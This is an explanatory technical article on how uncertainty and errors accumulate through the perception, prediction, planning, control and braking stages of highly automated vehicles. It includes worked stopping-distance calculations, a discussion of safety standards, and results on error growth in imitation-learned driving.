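# How uncertainty accumulates from perception to action in highly automated vehicles

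## The stages of automated driving and what can go wrong at each

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, usually within set limits of place, weather and speed. It works as a pipeline in which sensors record the surroundings, software turns the recordings into a description of the road and the people on it, further software chooses a path, and motors and valves steer and brake the vehicle along that path. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect how the vehicle steers or brakes, though it can also shrink or disappear in later stages. Engineers can test most stages separately, but the vehicle's safety depends on how imperfect stages behave together, which is much harder to establish.

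SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives with help from the system and must supervise it throughout; adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1. Highly automated vehicles are at Levels 3 to 5, and only systems at these levels count as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system drives by itself but may prompt a person to take over, and can keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone's help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

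### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.

Sensing comes first. Cameras record light, radar records echoes of radio waves, and lidar records reflections of laser pulses. This stage produces a stream of time-stamped images, distances and speeds, in which a pedestrian is still only a patch of colour and a cluster of laser returns. The data are useful only if the lenses are clean and each sensor points in the direction recorded in the vehicle's software.

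Perception software takes the sensor data and produces a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and velocity. It relies on the data resembling its training data. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, give the example of a pedestrian whose true state may be "standing still", while the software arrives at several hypotheses about it. The software may output a probability for each hypothesis or only a single estimate. If it outputs a single estimate, the later stages cannot distinguish a near-certain "standing still" from one that was only slightly more probable than "walking".

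Localisation runs alongside perception and estimates the car's position and heading. It combines satellite positioning, wheel speeds and motion sensors with matches between the sensor data and a stored map, so it depends on the map still being accurate. The sensors measure a pedestrian's position relative to the car, so an error in the car's position shifts both of them on the map by the same amount. The distance between them stays correct, but the system may place the pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road. A heading error of one degree shifts the mapped position of a pedestrian 30 metres away by about half a metre sideways.

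Prediction takes the objects and the map and produces possible paths for each object over the next few seconds, ideally with probabilities. A pedestrian whom the perception software has classified as a post gets no path. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why prediction is hard even when the classification is correct. Models of other road users lean towards normal behaviour because recorded traffic contains little abnormal or rule-breaking behaviour. People also react to the car. A pedestrian who notices it slowing may keep crossing, and one who notices it still approaching may jump back, so the right prediction depends on the car's plan, which has not been made yet.

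Planning software turns the predictions, the car's position and the route into a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Here it must choose between braking in the lane and steering around the pedestrian. The plan is sound only if she takes one of the predicted paths and the car can follow the trajectory. Every plan therefore includes an estimate, stated or not, of the road's grip.

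Control software compares the trajectory with the car's measured motion many times a second and issues steering and braking commands to reduce the difference. This feedback can correct for a brake that pulls slightly to one side, but not for a false measurement. If localisation places the car 30 centimetres too far to the left, the controller will hold it 30 centimetres too far to the right.

Actuation turns the controller's commands into forces. In a vehicle without pedals, a component such as a linear actuator translates an electronic command into physical braking force, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The controller's commands are appropriate when the brakes and tyres deliver roughly the force requested.

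Whether the car stops in time depends heavily on this last stage. If half a second passes between the pedestrian's step off the kerb and the first braking force, the car covers about 7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, takes another 14 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), and the car stops with about 9 metres to spare. This safety margin is the free distance ahead minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop. On a wet road with worn tyres, the car may manage only 4 m/s². Braking then takes about 24 metres, and the car stops about a metre too far. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed measuring the stopping distance of ADS-equipped vehicles from the moment the system transmits the braking command. Such a test would leave out the time the earlier stages need to detect the pedestrian and decide to stop.

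The pipeline is also a loop. As the car slows, its sensors record the scene again, and the software may detect a pedestrian it missed in the previous image, early enough that the error never affects the car's motion. This is called masking, and it works best against intermittent errors. It is less likely to help with glare, which will usually hide the pedestrian in the next image too.

The sensors and brakes are the same in every design, but not every vehicle has a separate component for each of the seven tasks. In a modular design, engineers build each stage as its own program, with an output that they can log, test and replace. In an end-to-end design, one neural network replaces most of the stages, and engineers train it to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. Such a network can pass more information between its layers than a list of objects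 holds, so it need not reduce several hypotheses to one best guess halfway through. However, engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect, so when the car brakes late, it is harder to tell whether the network missed a pedestrian or misjudged her path. Many designs lie in between, using a network that engineers train as a whole but that still outputs objects and predicted paths along the way.

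### Error, uncertainty and calibration

An error is the difference between a stage's output and the truth. If the software places the pedestrian at 32 metres and she is at 30, the error is 2 metres. Nobody knows the truth while the vehicle is on the road, so measurement science works with uncertainty, which is how far the output may be from the truth, whether or not the system reports it. Czarnecki and Salay argue that engineers should treat all perception this way, including the sorting of objects into classes, and trace every source of random and systematic error as they would for a laboratory instrument. Random errors vary from reading to reading, and averaging reduces them. A systematic error, such as that of a radar on a bent bracket, is in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. Engineers who find its cause can correct for it, but they remain uncertain whether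 the correction is adequate.

Uncertainty can also be classified by its cause. Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add ontological uncertainty, which comes from relevant things that a model leaves out because nobody knew they existed. They give the example of a universe with two known planets. An observer who records the planets' positions for long enough can estimate the probability of finding one in a particular region, but its position at a given instant remains uncertain, which is aleatory uncertainty. The estimated probabilities also carry epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more observations. An unknown third planet is a source of ontological uncertainty, and it eventually makes the other two move in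 a way that no two-planet model allows.

The scheme is less tidy when applied to real traffic. If a model contains only the pedestrian's position and speed, whether she will stop at the kerb is a matter of chance. It is less so if the model also includes the direction of her gaze. Gansch and Adee accept that randomness is a property of the model as well as of the thing it describes. They also concede that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough test for telling them apart.

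The scheme is still useful because different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. More recordings of people at kerbs will improve a probability estimate but won't help with a kind of road user that appears in none of them. Gansch and Adee list redundant sensors and networks that estimate their own uncertainty as ways to tolerate uncertainty in operation. They expect these to help little with ontological uncertainty, since designers can build in only what they know, and put more trust in observing vehicles after release and updating them.

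The wider literature agrees on little beyond the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) compared taxonomies for systems that join computers to physical processes, including cars. It found that they used this split consistently, but it counted nine definitions under five names for the "location" of uncertainty, the place in a model where it arises. An engineer who reads that two teams have both dealt with "model uncertainty" therefore cannot assume they dealt with the same thing.

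Czarnecki and Salay's list of seven factors behind the uncertainty of learned perception is more practical for tracing a particular failure. The three that belong to development are a vague concept (is someone pushing a bicycle a pedestrian?), gaps in the situations chosen for training and testing, and mistakes by the people who label the data. The other four, which also need checking on the road, are how much the sensors can record given distance, darkness and obstructions; the properties of the sensors; what the model has actually learned; and whether operation still resembles training. The last factor covers both a sensor that has slipped out of alignment and a type of scene missing from the training data.

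Software can detect unfamiliar input to some extent. Engineers train a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the training images. At run time, it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is novel. A monitor, which is a component that checks the others, can then trigger more cautious driving.

Such warnings, like any reported uncertainty, are only as reliable as their calibration, which is how closely the uncertainty a component reports matches the errors it makes. If a detector reports "pedestrian" with 90% confidence a thousand times, about 900 of those objects should be pedestrians. (Engineers also use "calibrating" to mean aligning a sensor.) Good calibration does not make a detector accurate, since a detector that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if it reports suitably low confidence. Calibration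 also does not carry over from one set of conditions to another. A detector calibrated on clear days may still report 90% confidence in fog, where far fewer of its detections are right.

### Limits, modes and fallback

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of road, weather, speed and location conditions for which engineers design it. Conditions near the boundary of an ODD change gradually. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its map, its other sensors and the car in front, and keeps driving. When they fade again for longer, it prompts the person to take over. Marko and colleagues argue that no one can specify an ODD completely, because anything physically possible can happen on a real road; a cyclist may appear even on a motorway, where cycling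 is illegal.

Normal driving, reduced-speed driving, emergency braking, pulling over and human control are modes, or distinct ways of operating, and a mode change is a discrete switch between them. SAE International has deprecated the term "driving mode", but its text uses "limp-home mode" for a vehicle that continues with restricted speed or steering. Fallback is what the system or a person does when normal automated driving cannot continue. A successful fallback may end in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The safety of that state depends on where the vehicle stops. GlobalAutoRegs publishes drafting notes for new United Nations rules, in which the possible end states range from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking space.

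### Four sources of trouble

Degraded sensors are the most familiar source of uncertainty. A low sun can saturate part of the forward camera's image, leaving no contrast for the software to detect a pedestrian there. The camera is undamaged and works normally again a few minutes later. A film of mud on the lens has a similar effect but lasts until someone cleans it off.

Learned components can fail on input unlike their training data, even when the sensors deliver a perfect image. Face masks on pedestrians would make little difference to a human driver, but Marko and colleagues wrote in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic that perception software might need retraining once pedestrians everywhere wore them.

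Security weaknesses let someone falsify a signal. Automated vehicles may take in maps, weather data and messages about what other vehicles are about to do. Marko and colleagues warn that another road user's system, and not only a criminal, might send false data to gain an unfair advantage. For example, a car could announce a lane change it will not make so that the vehicle behind drops back and leaves a gap. This can happen even when the receiving software and every sensor work as designed.

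Finally, actuators and tyres may not do exactly what the controller commands. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper makes a Level 4 vehicle pull to the left whenever it brakes. The ADS detects the deviation, steers to compensate and goes into limp-home mode until it can stop safely. Worn tyres on a wet road are harder to detect in advance, because the reduced grip may show only when the vehicle brakes hard.

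Heavy rain can cause several of these problems at once. It blurs camera images, weakens lidar returns and makes the road slippery, so the system detects the pedestrian later, just when the car needs more room to stop. Because rain is a common cause, meaning one condition that degrades several components together, redundant sensors protect against it less than one would expect from their number.

### Three standards, divided by cause

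Czarnecki and Salay define the safety of an automated driving system as the absence of unreasonable crash risk from inadequate behaviour, malfunctions or security vulnerabilities. The car industry has a separate standard for each of these three sources of risk.

ISO 26262 covers faults in which part of an electrical or electronic system, including its software, deviates from its specification. Gansch and Adee point out that this approach requires a sufficiently complete specification, which nobody can write for a system that has to interpret what happens on public roads. The 2018 edition is still current, and ISO has circulated drafts of its successor to its members for comment.

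ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's specification or performance is insufficient. Examples include a dazzled camera and a neural network that fails on unfamiliar input. The current edition is the first, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). A second had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status*, expected work on a second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years. That edition will still exclude systems outside the vehicle and refer to other standards for them. If someone tampers with a map on a remote server, the standard covers the vehicle's interface but not the server.

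No standard in this division is specific to actuators. ISO 26262 covers an electronic fault in a brake but not a worn tyre, because that is not an electronic fault. ISO 21448 can cover a slippery road as a condition that the system must handle, but ISO does not intend it for established functions such as stability control, which also plays a part in an emergency stop.

A hazard with several causes can therefore pass each analysis and still be a hazard. The car in the earlier example stops with 9 metres to spare. If spray on the lens delays detection by another half second, the car uses up 7 of those metres and stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. If an electronic fault weakens the brakes so that the car slows at 5.5 m/s² instead of 7, it uses up about 4 metres and stops with 5 or 6 to spare. An analyst working to ISO 21448 could accept the delay, given sound brakes, and an analyst working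 to ISO 26262 could accept the weaker brakes, given timely detection. With both at once, the car stops more than a metre too far. The standards do not forbid studying the combination, and the new draft of ISO 26262 notes that other safety standards can complement it. But to study it, someone has to drop the assumption that everything covered by the other standard works normally.

A fault tree, a common method of safety analysis, uses AND and OR gates to link events that either happen or do not. But performance can also vary by degree, as when a detection comes half a second late, and Gansch and Adee list poor handling of such normal but imperfect performance among the method's shortcomings. Security complicates the analysis further, as Marko and colleagues observe, because an attacker can deliberately trigger a component meant to detect attacks and so force the vehicle into its defensive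 response. The cause then falls under one standard and the resulting hazard, such as a car stopped in fast traffic, under another.

Regulators have begun to set requirements for the vehicle as a whole. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. A crash that happened only because a dirty lens and a weak brake occurred together counts against that requirement as much as a crash with a single cause.

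## How errors add, cancel or grow: the calculations

An error in one stage of the pipeline can grow, shrink or disappear on its way to the brakes. Engineers can calculate much of this in advance if they know how strongly each stage reacts to its inputs and which errors tend to occur together. Which errors occur together is usually harder to determine.

### Passing uncertainty from one stage to the next

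Consider the software that places a pedestrian on the map from her distance and direction. Suppose the measured distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the direction one of 1 degree. (The standard deviation is the typical size of a random error, and its square is the variance.) The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of the resulting position is first-order propagation:

Σ′ ≈ J Σ Jᵀ + Q

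Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a square table with each input's variance on the diagonal and covariances in the other cells. A covariance measures how much two errors tend to rise and fall together. J, the Jacobian matrix, holds the sensitivities, each of which is the change in one output per unit of change in one input. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and J appears twice because variance grows with the square of the sensitivity. Q is the covariance matrix of the errors that the stage itself adds, which are assumed to be unrelated to the errors in the inputs. Σ′ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The term J Σ Jᵀ comes from measurement science, where the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2023) calls it the "law of propagation of uncertainty".

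If the pedestrian is straight ahead at 30 metres, her estimated position along the road changes by one metre for each metre of error in the distance, so its standard deviation is also 0.3 metres. Her estimated sideways position changes by 30 metres per radian of error in the direction, so an error of one degree (about 0.0175 radians) shifts it by 0.52 metres. If the camera's clock also runs slightly out of step with the rest of the car and adds a random sideways error of 0.4 metres, the variances add and the total is √(0.52² + 0.4²), or 0.66 metres. At 60 metres, the direction error alone would shift her estimated position by more than a metre.

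Σ′ then becomes the Σ of the next stage, so the sensitivities multiply from stage to stage. A prediction stage turns an error of 0.5 m/s in the pedestrian's walking speed into a position error of 1.5 metres after three seconds. If the planner would brake equally hard wherever she stood in the lane, that error has almost no effect on the braking.

All the variances must be on the same scale before they are added. In a worked example from ISO's guide to measurement uncertainty, the certificate for an instrument that compares lengths gives a random error of 0.01 micrometres at 95% confidence and a systematic error of 0.02 micrometres at three standard deviations. The analyst converts these to standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.007 micrometres, then squares and adds them. In a car, if the radar's "±2 metres" means one standard deviation and the lidar's figure means three, software that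 treats the two figures as equivalent will give the lidar too little weight.

First-order propagation approximates each stage as a straight line over the range of the error. This works well for geometry with small errors and less well where the response curves. It fails for a yes-or-no output, such as whether a detector's confidence has passed the threshold for braking, because the output's sensitivity to its input is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The main alternative is to draw thousands of random inputs, run the stage on each and measure the spread of the results. This avoids the straight-line approximation, but a car cannot run a large perception network thousands of times for every image.

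The formula also assumes that each stage outputs its uncertainty and that the next stage uses it. In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) tested whether passing uncertainty on helps a simulated drone. A perception network condensed each camera image into ten numbers, and five control networks turned these into velocity commands for flying through a circuit of gates. In one version, the perception network's output also reflected epistemic uncertainty about its own weights. That drone passed an average of 19.8 gates on mildly irregular circuits, against 17.7 for a similar system without this information. On more irregular circuits, the averages were 9.2 and 6.0. However, the estimated uncertainty of its final commands matched the actual errors less well, with a calibration error of 0.0070 against 0.0013 for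 the similar system.

### Correlated errors and common causes

Suppose three stages each add an error with a standard deviation of 2 metres to the same distance estimate. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the combined standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5 metres. This is less than the sum of 6 metres because independent errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the errors are fully correlated, they never cancel. The covariances add another 24 to the variance, bringing it to 36, so the combined standard deviation is 6 metres. A designer who assumes independence in this case will understate the uncertainty by about 40%.

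Redundant sensors reduce error through the same cancellation. If three sensors each have a 2-metre error and those errors are independent, their average has an error of about 1.2 metres. If the errors are fully correlated, averaging leaves the error at 2 metres. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of sensors, the average of three has an error of about 1.6 metres, and adding more sensors cannot reduce it below about 1.4 metres.

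Missed detections behave in a similar way, and the effect is larger. If each of three sensors misses a pedestrian once in 100 encounters and the misses are independent, all three miss her once in a million. Now suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, heavy rain makes each sensor independently miss half the time. Each sensor's overall miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.05%. But in that rain all three miss together one time in eight, or in 125 encounters per million. This common cause makes a joint failure more than a hundred times as likely, yet testing each sensor on its own would barely reveal it. Recordings made mostly in dry weather would not help much either, because they contain so little heavy rain.

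Correlation can also make errors cancel. For example, a localisation error that shifts the car and the pedestrian equally on the map doesn't change the distance between them. Software that ignored the covariance would treat a shift of 2 metres as two independent errors and report an uncertainty of 2.8 metres in that distance. The car might then brake for no reason.

### What filters and feedback remove

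A filter combines readings over time. If each image gives the pedestrian's distance with an independent random error of 2 metres, the average of 16 images has an error of 0.5 metres, because random error falls with the square root of the number of readings. Suppose the camera also has a slight tilt that makes every distance come out half a metre too long. After 100 images, the random error is down to 0.2 metres but the bias is still 0.5 metres. The typical total error is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54 metres. A filter without any information about the tilt will report an error of only 0.2 metres, so although averaging has made the estimate more accurate, the reported uncertainty is now much too small.

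Averaging also adds delay. At ten images a second, the average position over the last 16 lags about 1.1 metres behind a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s. Engineers therefore often use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be now and corrects the prediction with the latest measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. If both have an error of 2 metres and the errors are independent, the corrected estimate has an error of 1.4 metres. The filter calculates the variance of its prediction with the propagation formula, using Q to allow for changes of pace. If the designer sets Q too low, the filter will give too much weight to its prediction when the pedestrian suddenly starts to run.

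Feedback has a comparable effect on the car's own motion. Suppose that at each step the controller removes a fifth of the measured sideways offset from the lane centre. An offset of 1 metre shrinks to 80 centimetres, then 64, and after ten steps to 11. Feedback also limits the build-up of random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. If each step adds a random offset of typically 10 centimetres to the left or right, the typical total after 100 steps is 1 metre without correction, but levels off at about 17 centimetres with feedback. Fault-injection experiments, in which engineers plant errors on purpose, can test how often real software masks errors in this way.

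Like averaging, feedback cannot remove a measurement's bias, and a stronger correction only brings the car to the wrong position sooner. A correction that is too strong or too late can even make errors grow. In the example, each step multiplies the offset by 0.8. If each step multiplied it by 1.1 instead, an offset of one centimetre would grow to more than a metre in 50 steps.

### A worked example: stopping from 72 km/h

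These separate errors can all be expressed in metres of safety margin. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a steady deceleration a, needs vt + v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. If the car can reliably detect a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead, it has a margin of 36.7 metres.

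| Condition | Detection (m) | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 80 | 0.5 | 6 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| Shorter detection | 60 | 0.5 | 6 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| Longer delay | 80 | 0.8 | 6 | 49.3 | 30.7 |
| Weaker braking | 80 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 54.4 | 25.6 |
| All three | 60 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 60.4 | −0.4 |
| All three, at 22 m/s | 60 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 71.4 | −11.4 |

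Any one of the three problems leaves a margin of at least 16.7 metres. Any two leave at least 5.6 metres, so testing them in pairs would not reveal a crash. With all three, the car stops 0.4 metres too far. The losses of 20, 6 and 11.1 metres add up to slightly more than the original margin, without any of them amplifying another. Heavy rain could cause all three problems at once. It could cause the delay because the software may wait for more images before it confirms an obstacle.

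An error in speed interacts with the errors in delay and braking, because speed appears in both terms of the formula and is squared in one of them. Suppose the car's speed estimate is 20 m/s when the true speed is 22. Separately, the speed error lengthens the stopping distance by 8.0 metres, the longer delay by 6.0 and the weaker braking by 11.1, for a total of 25.1 metres. Together they lengthen it by 28.0. The extra 2.9 metres arise because the car covers more ground during the added delay and the weaker brakes have more speed to remove. With detection at 60 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, compared with 2 m/s if its true speed were 20 m/s.

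First-order propagation underestimates the increase in stopping distance. At the design values, the stopping distance grows by 3.8 metres for each additional m/s of speed, by 20 metres for each second of delay and by 5.6 metres for each m/s² of lost braking. Multiplying these sensitivities by the three errors and adding the results gives 22.0 metres, which is 6 metres less than the true increase. Treating the errors as independent standard deviations gives only 12.8 metres. Most of that larger shortfall comes from assuming independence, and the rest comes from the linear approximation.

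### Growth over time in learned driving

The stopping calculation covers a single manoeuvre. Over a longer drive, each decision changes what the sensors record next, and an early error can lead to further ones. The theory of how such errors accumulate is most developed for imitation learning, in which engineers train a network to copy the recorded actions of an expert (a human driver or another program). Many end-to-end driving systems learn this way.

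*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the expected total penalty for a network trained to imitate an expert driver is at most εT² higher than the expert's. Here ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own driving, and T, the horizon, is the number of decisions. Each wrong decision carries a penalty of at most 1. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and may take the car somewhere the expert never went, for which the network has no training. In the worst case, all the remaining steps, up to T of them, then go wrong too.

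At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving take 100 steps. If ε is 0.001 and mistakes have no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes in that time is 0.1, whereas the bound is 10. Over 20 seconds, the expected number rises to 0.2 and the bound to 40. No more than T steps can go wrong, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT². In this example, the two are equal at 100 seconds.

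The bound describes a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach quadratic growth, but a car that drifts a little and steers back loses only a few steps. The underlying mechanism is still real. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested an end-to-end model called garage at junctions in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. When the model started from positions on the human driver's path, it planned to be outside a metre-wide corridor around that path two seconds later in 2–3% of images. From positions it had reached by its own driving, the share was 12%.

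Interactive training addresses this gap. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method developed by Ross and colleagues, engineers first train a network on the expert's driving. They then let the network drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the excess cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations that the network itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

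Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A network that only copied a human expert did not improve with more of the expert's laps, since the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

Real traffic makes the condition about recovery harder to meet. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined the moments just before simulated collisions and found that in roughly 30% of them the expert program's own plan would still have led to a crash. The expert usually braked along its planned route, sometimes too late. They therefore let it also steer around obstacles, and had it take over close to the last moment when a crash could still be avoided. With this training, a driving model's score on long simulated routes doubled from 22 to 44, and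 its success rate in unfamiliar situations rose from 55% to 66%.

Gao and colleagues started each of 99 turns from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds, 25 to 40 metres before the junction. The models had removed the differences in heading and speed by 10 metres before the junction, but they corrected much less inside it. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry made three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though only when it was rotated to one side, which differed between models. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres made them fail 1 of 176. When the researchers rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, about half of the failed turns succeeded. The same feedback loop can therefore mask an error on a straight approach but fail to contain it in the junction a few seconds later.

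They also trained the lane-keeping model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system not designed for turns at junctions. In one simulator, the share of turns it passed rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded human drives and to 76% after DAgger. Only part of DAgger's gain came from the situations that the model had reached by itself, since leaving those out lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across three simulators. After training to recover from deliberate pushes off its line, the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them, but it did no better on undisturbed turns.

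Theorists disagree about how necessary interactive training is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error from plain copying can also grow only in proportion to the horizon. Their proof requires a training objective that penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, a consistent expert whose behaviour the network can represent, and the same network at every time step. Without further assumptions, they found no general advantage for interactive training, although they expect it to help in practice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise concludes that interactive training cannot improve on copying in the worst case.

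These proofs are less reassuring for steering, because a network that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree, whereas one that picks one of four buttons can match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. This happens because the expert's recordings lack information the network needs. The paper constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished from the recordings, and copying one system's expert destabilises the other system. In the paper's simulation of such a case, plain copying ended up worse than no control at all.

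The exponential growth result holds for networks that respond smoothly, have no randomness or only simple added noise, and learn from the expert's recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the network carried out several planned actions before observing again, or when the expert's data were varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reconciles this result with the more reassuring proofs, which assume a closeness to the expert that is not achievable with continuous actions. A low error rate on recorded drives therefore cannot by itself rule out exponential divergence, although these findings do not show that a particular car will diverge this way.

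Interactive training also requires someone to label the new situations, which *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies as a limit on DAgger's scale. For predicting other vehicles' paths, its method lets the model drift and then trains it towards the recorded future. In a simulator, a program with full knowledge of the scene can provide the labels easily, but the training is then only as good as that program and the simulator.

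### From a safety requirement back to each stage

All the calculations so far run forwards, from an error to its consequences. A designer often needs the reverse, which is how much error a stage may make if the whole car is to be safe enough. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, start from the requirement

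P(C(u) > c) < α

Here u is the pipeline's final output, such as a trajectory, and C(u) is a cost that measures how bad it is. The designer chooses the limit c and the probability α with which the cost may exceed it. To derive a requirement for one stage, they split the probability into cases:

Σ P(C(u) > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α

Σ means a sum over all cases. The scenario z might be "another vehicle is close", and l describes the stage's reported uncertainty together with its actual error. P(z) is how often the scenario occurs, and P(l | z) is how often the stage produces the combination l in that scenario. The first factor is the probability that the later stages exceed the cost limit for a given z and l, which engineers estimate by running those stages on data. Once they know this probability and P(z), the inequality restricts P(l | z), which gives the requirement on the stage.

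How often predictions must be good depends on the planner that uses them. In an invented case with one scenario, the planner exceeds the cost limit 2% of the time after a good prediction and 30% of the time after a bad one. If the planner may exceed the limit 5% of the time (α = 5%), at most about 11% of predictions may be bad. With a more cautious planner that exceeds the limit only 10% of the time after a bad prediction, up to 37.5% may be bad.

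Deglurkar and colleagues applied the analysis to a pipeline that predicted the path of the nearest road user, planned the car's own path and refined it with a controller. They used 12,452 cases from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, and varied the reported uncertainty while keeping each prediction fixed. One planner kept further away from the other road user as the uncertainty rose. This made it less likely to exceed the limit on a safety cost based on the smallest distance to other road users, but more likely to exceed the limit on a broader cost that also counted progress, lane position and smoothness. A second planner responded to uncertainty by keeping to its lane, and in most cases it did best when the reported uncertainty was around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher reported uncertainty can therefore make a planner perform worse even when the prediction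 is the same.

Their other analysis measures how much input error the pipeline tolerates. The researchers varied the other road user's last recorded acceleration and steering rate over a wide range, and found the share of that range in which the average cost stayed below a limit. They compared five designs, using two measures of uncertainty: the spread around the most likely path, and doubt about which manoeuvre the road user will choose.

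| Planner's response to uncertainty | Input errors tolerated, broad cost | Input errors tolerated, safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, using path spread | 0% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, using doubt about manoeuvre | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Keeps to lane, using path spread | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps to lane, using doubt about manoeuvre | 100% | 0% |

The lane-keeping planners tolerated all the tested errors under one standard and none under the other. The percentages depend on where the researchers set the cost limits, so manufacturers can use them to compare designs but not to determine how large an error is safe. The comparison also does not support a general rule that using uncertainty makes a car more robust, because keeping a distance based on path spread lowered the tolerance under the broad cost from 9.2% to zero.

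Both analyses assume an open loop. The pipeline produces one plan from a stretch of recorded history, and the researchers score that plan without letting the car drive along it and sense the scene again. The analyses therefore don't capture how the next measurement might correct an error, or how an error might lead the car into a situation where it makes more. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave closed loops to future work. Their requirement on a prediction stage could be too strict where feedback masks errors and too lax where errors accumulate, as at the junctions that Gao and colleagues tested.

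*Identifying Admissible Uncertainty Bounds for the Input of Planning Algorithms* (2021) considers the planner alone. It describes a search for bounds on each input within which, with a chosen probability, measurement errors change the plan by no more than an acceptable amount. The search combines numerical optimisation with a sensitivity analysis that identifies inputs with little effect. In a test with a model of a driver entering a roundabout, the bounds depended on both the situation and the planner. Engineers can compare such bounds with the accuracy of their sensors to find weaknesses in the planner before release, or to decide when missing information calls for a more cautious manoeuvre. However, the bounds are based on changes in the plan rather than the resulting harm, so a planner that ignored a pedestrian would have very wide bounds on the pedestrian's position.

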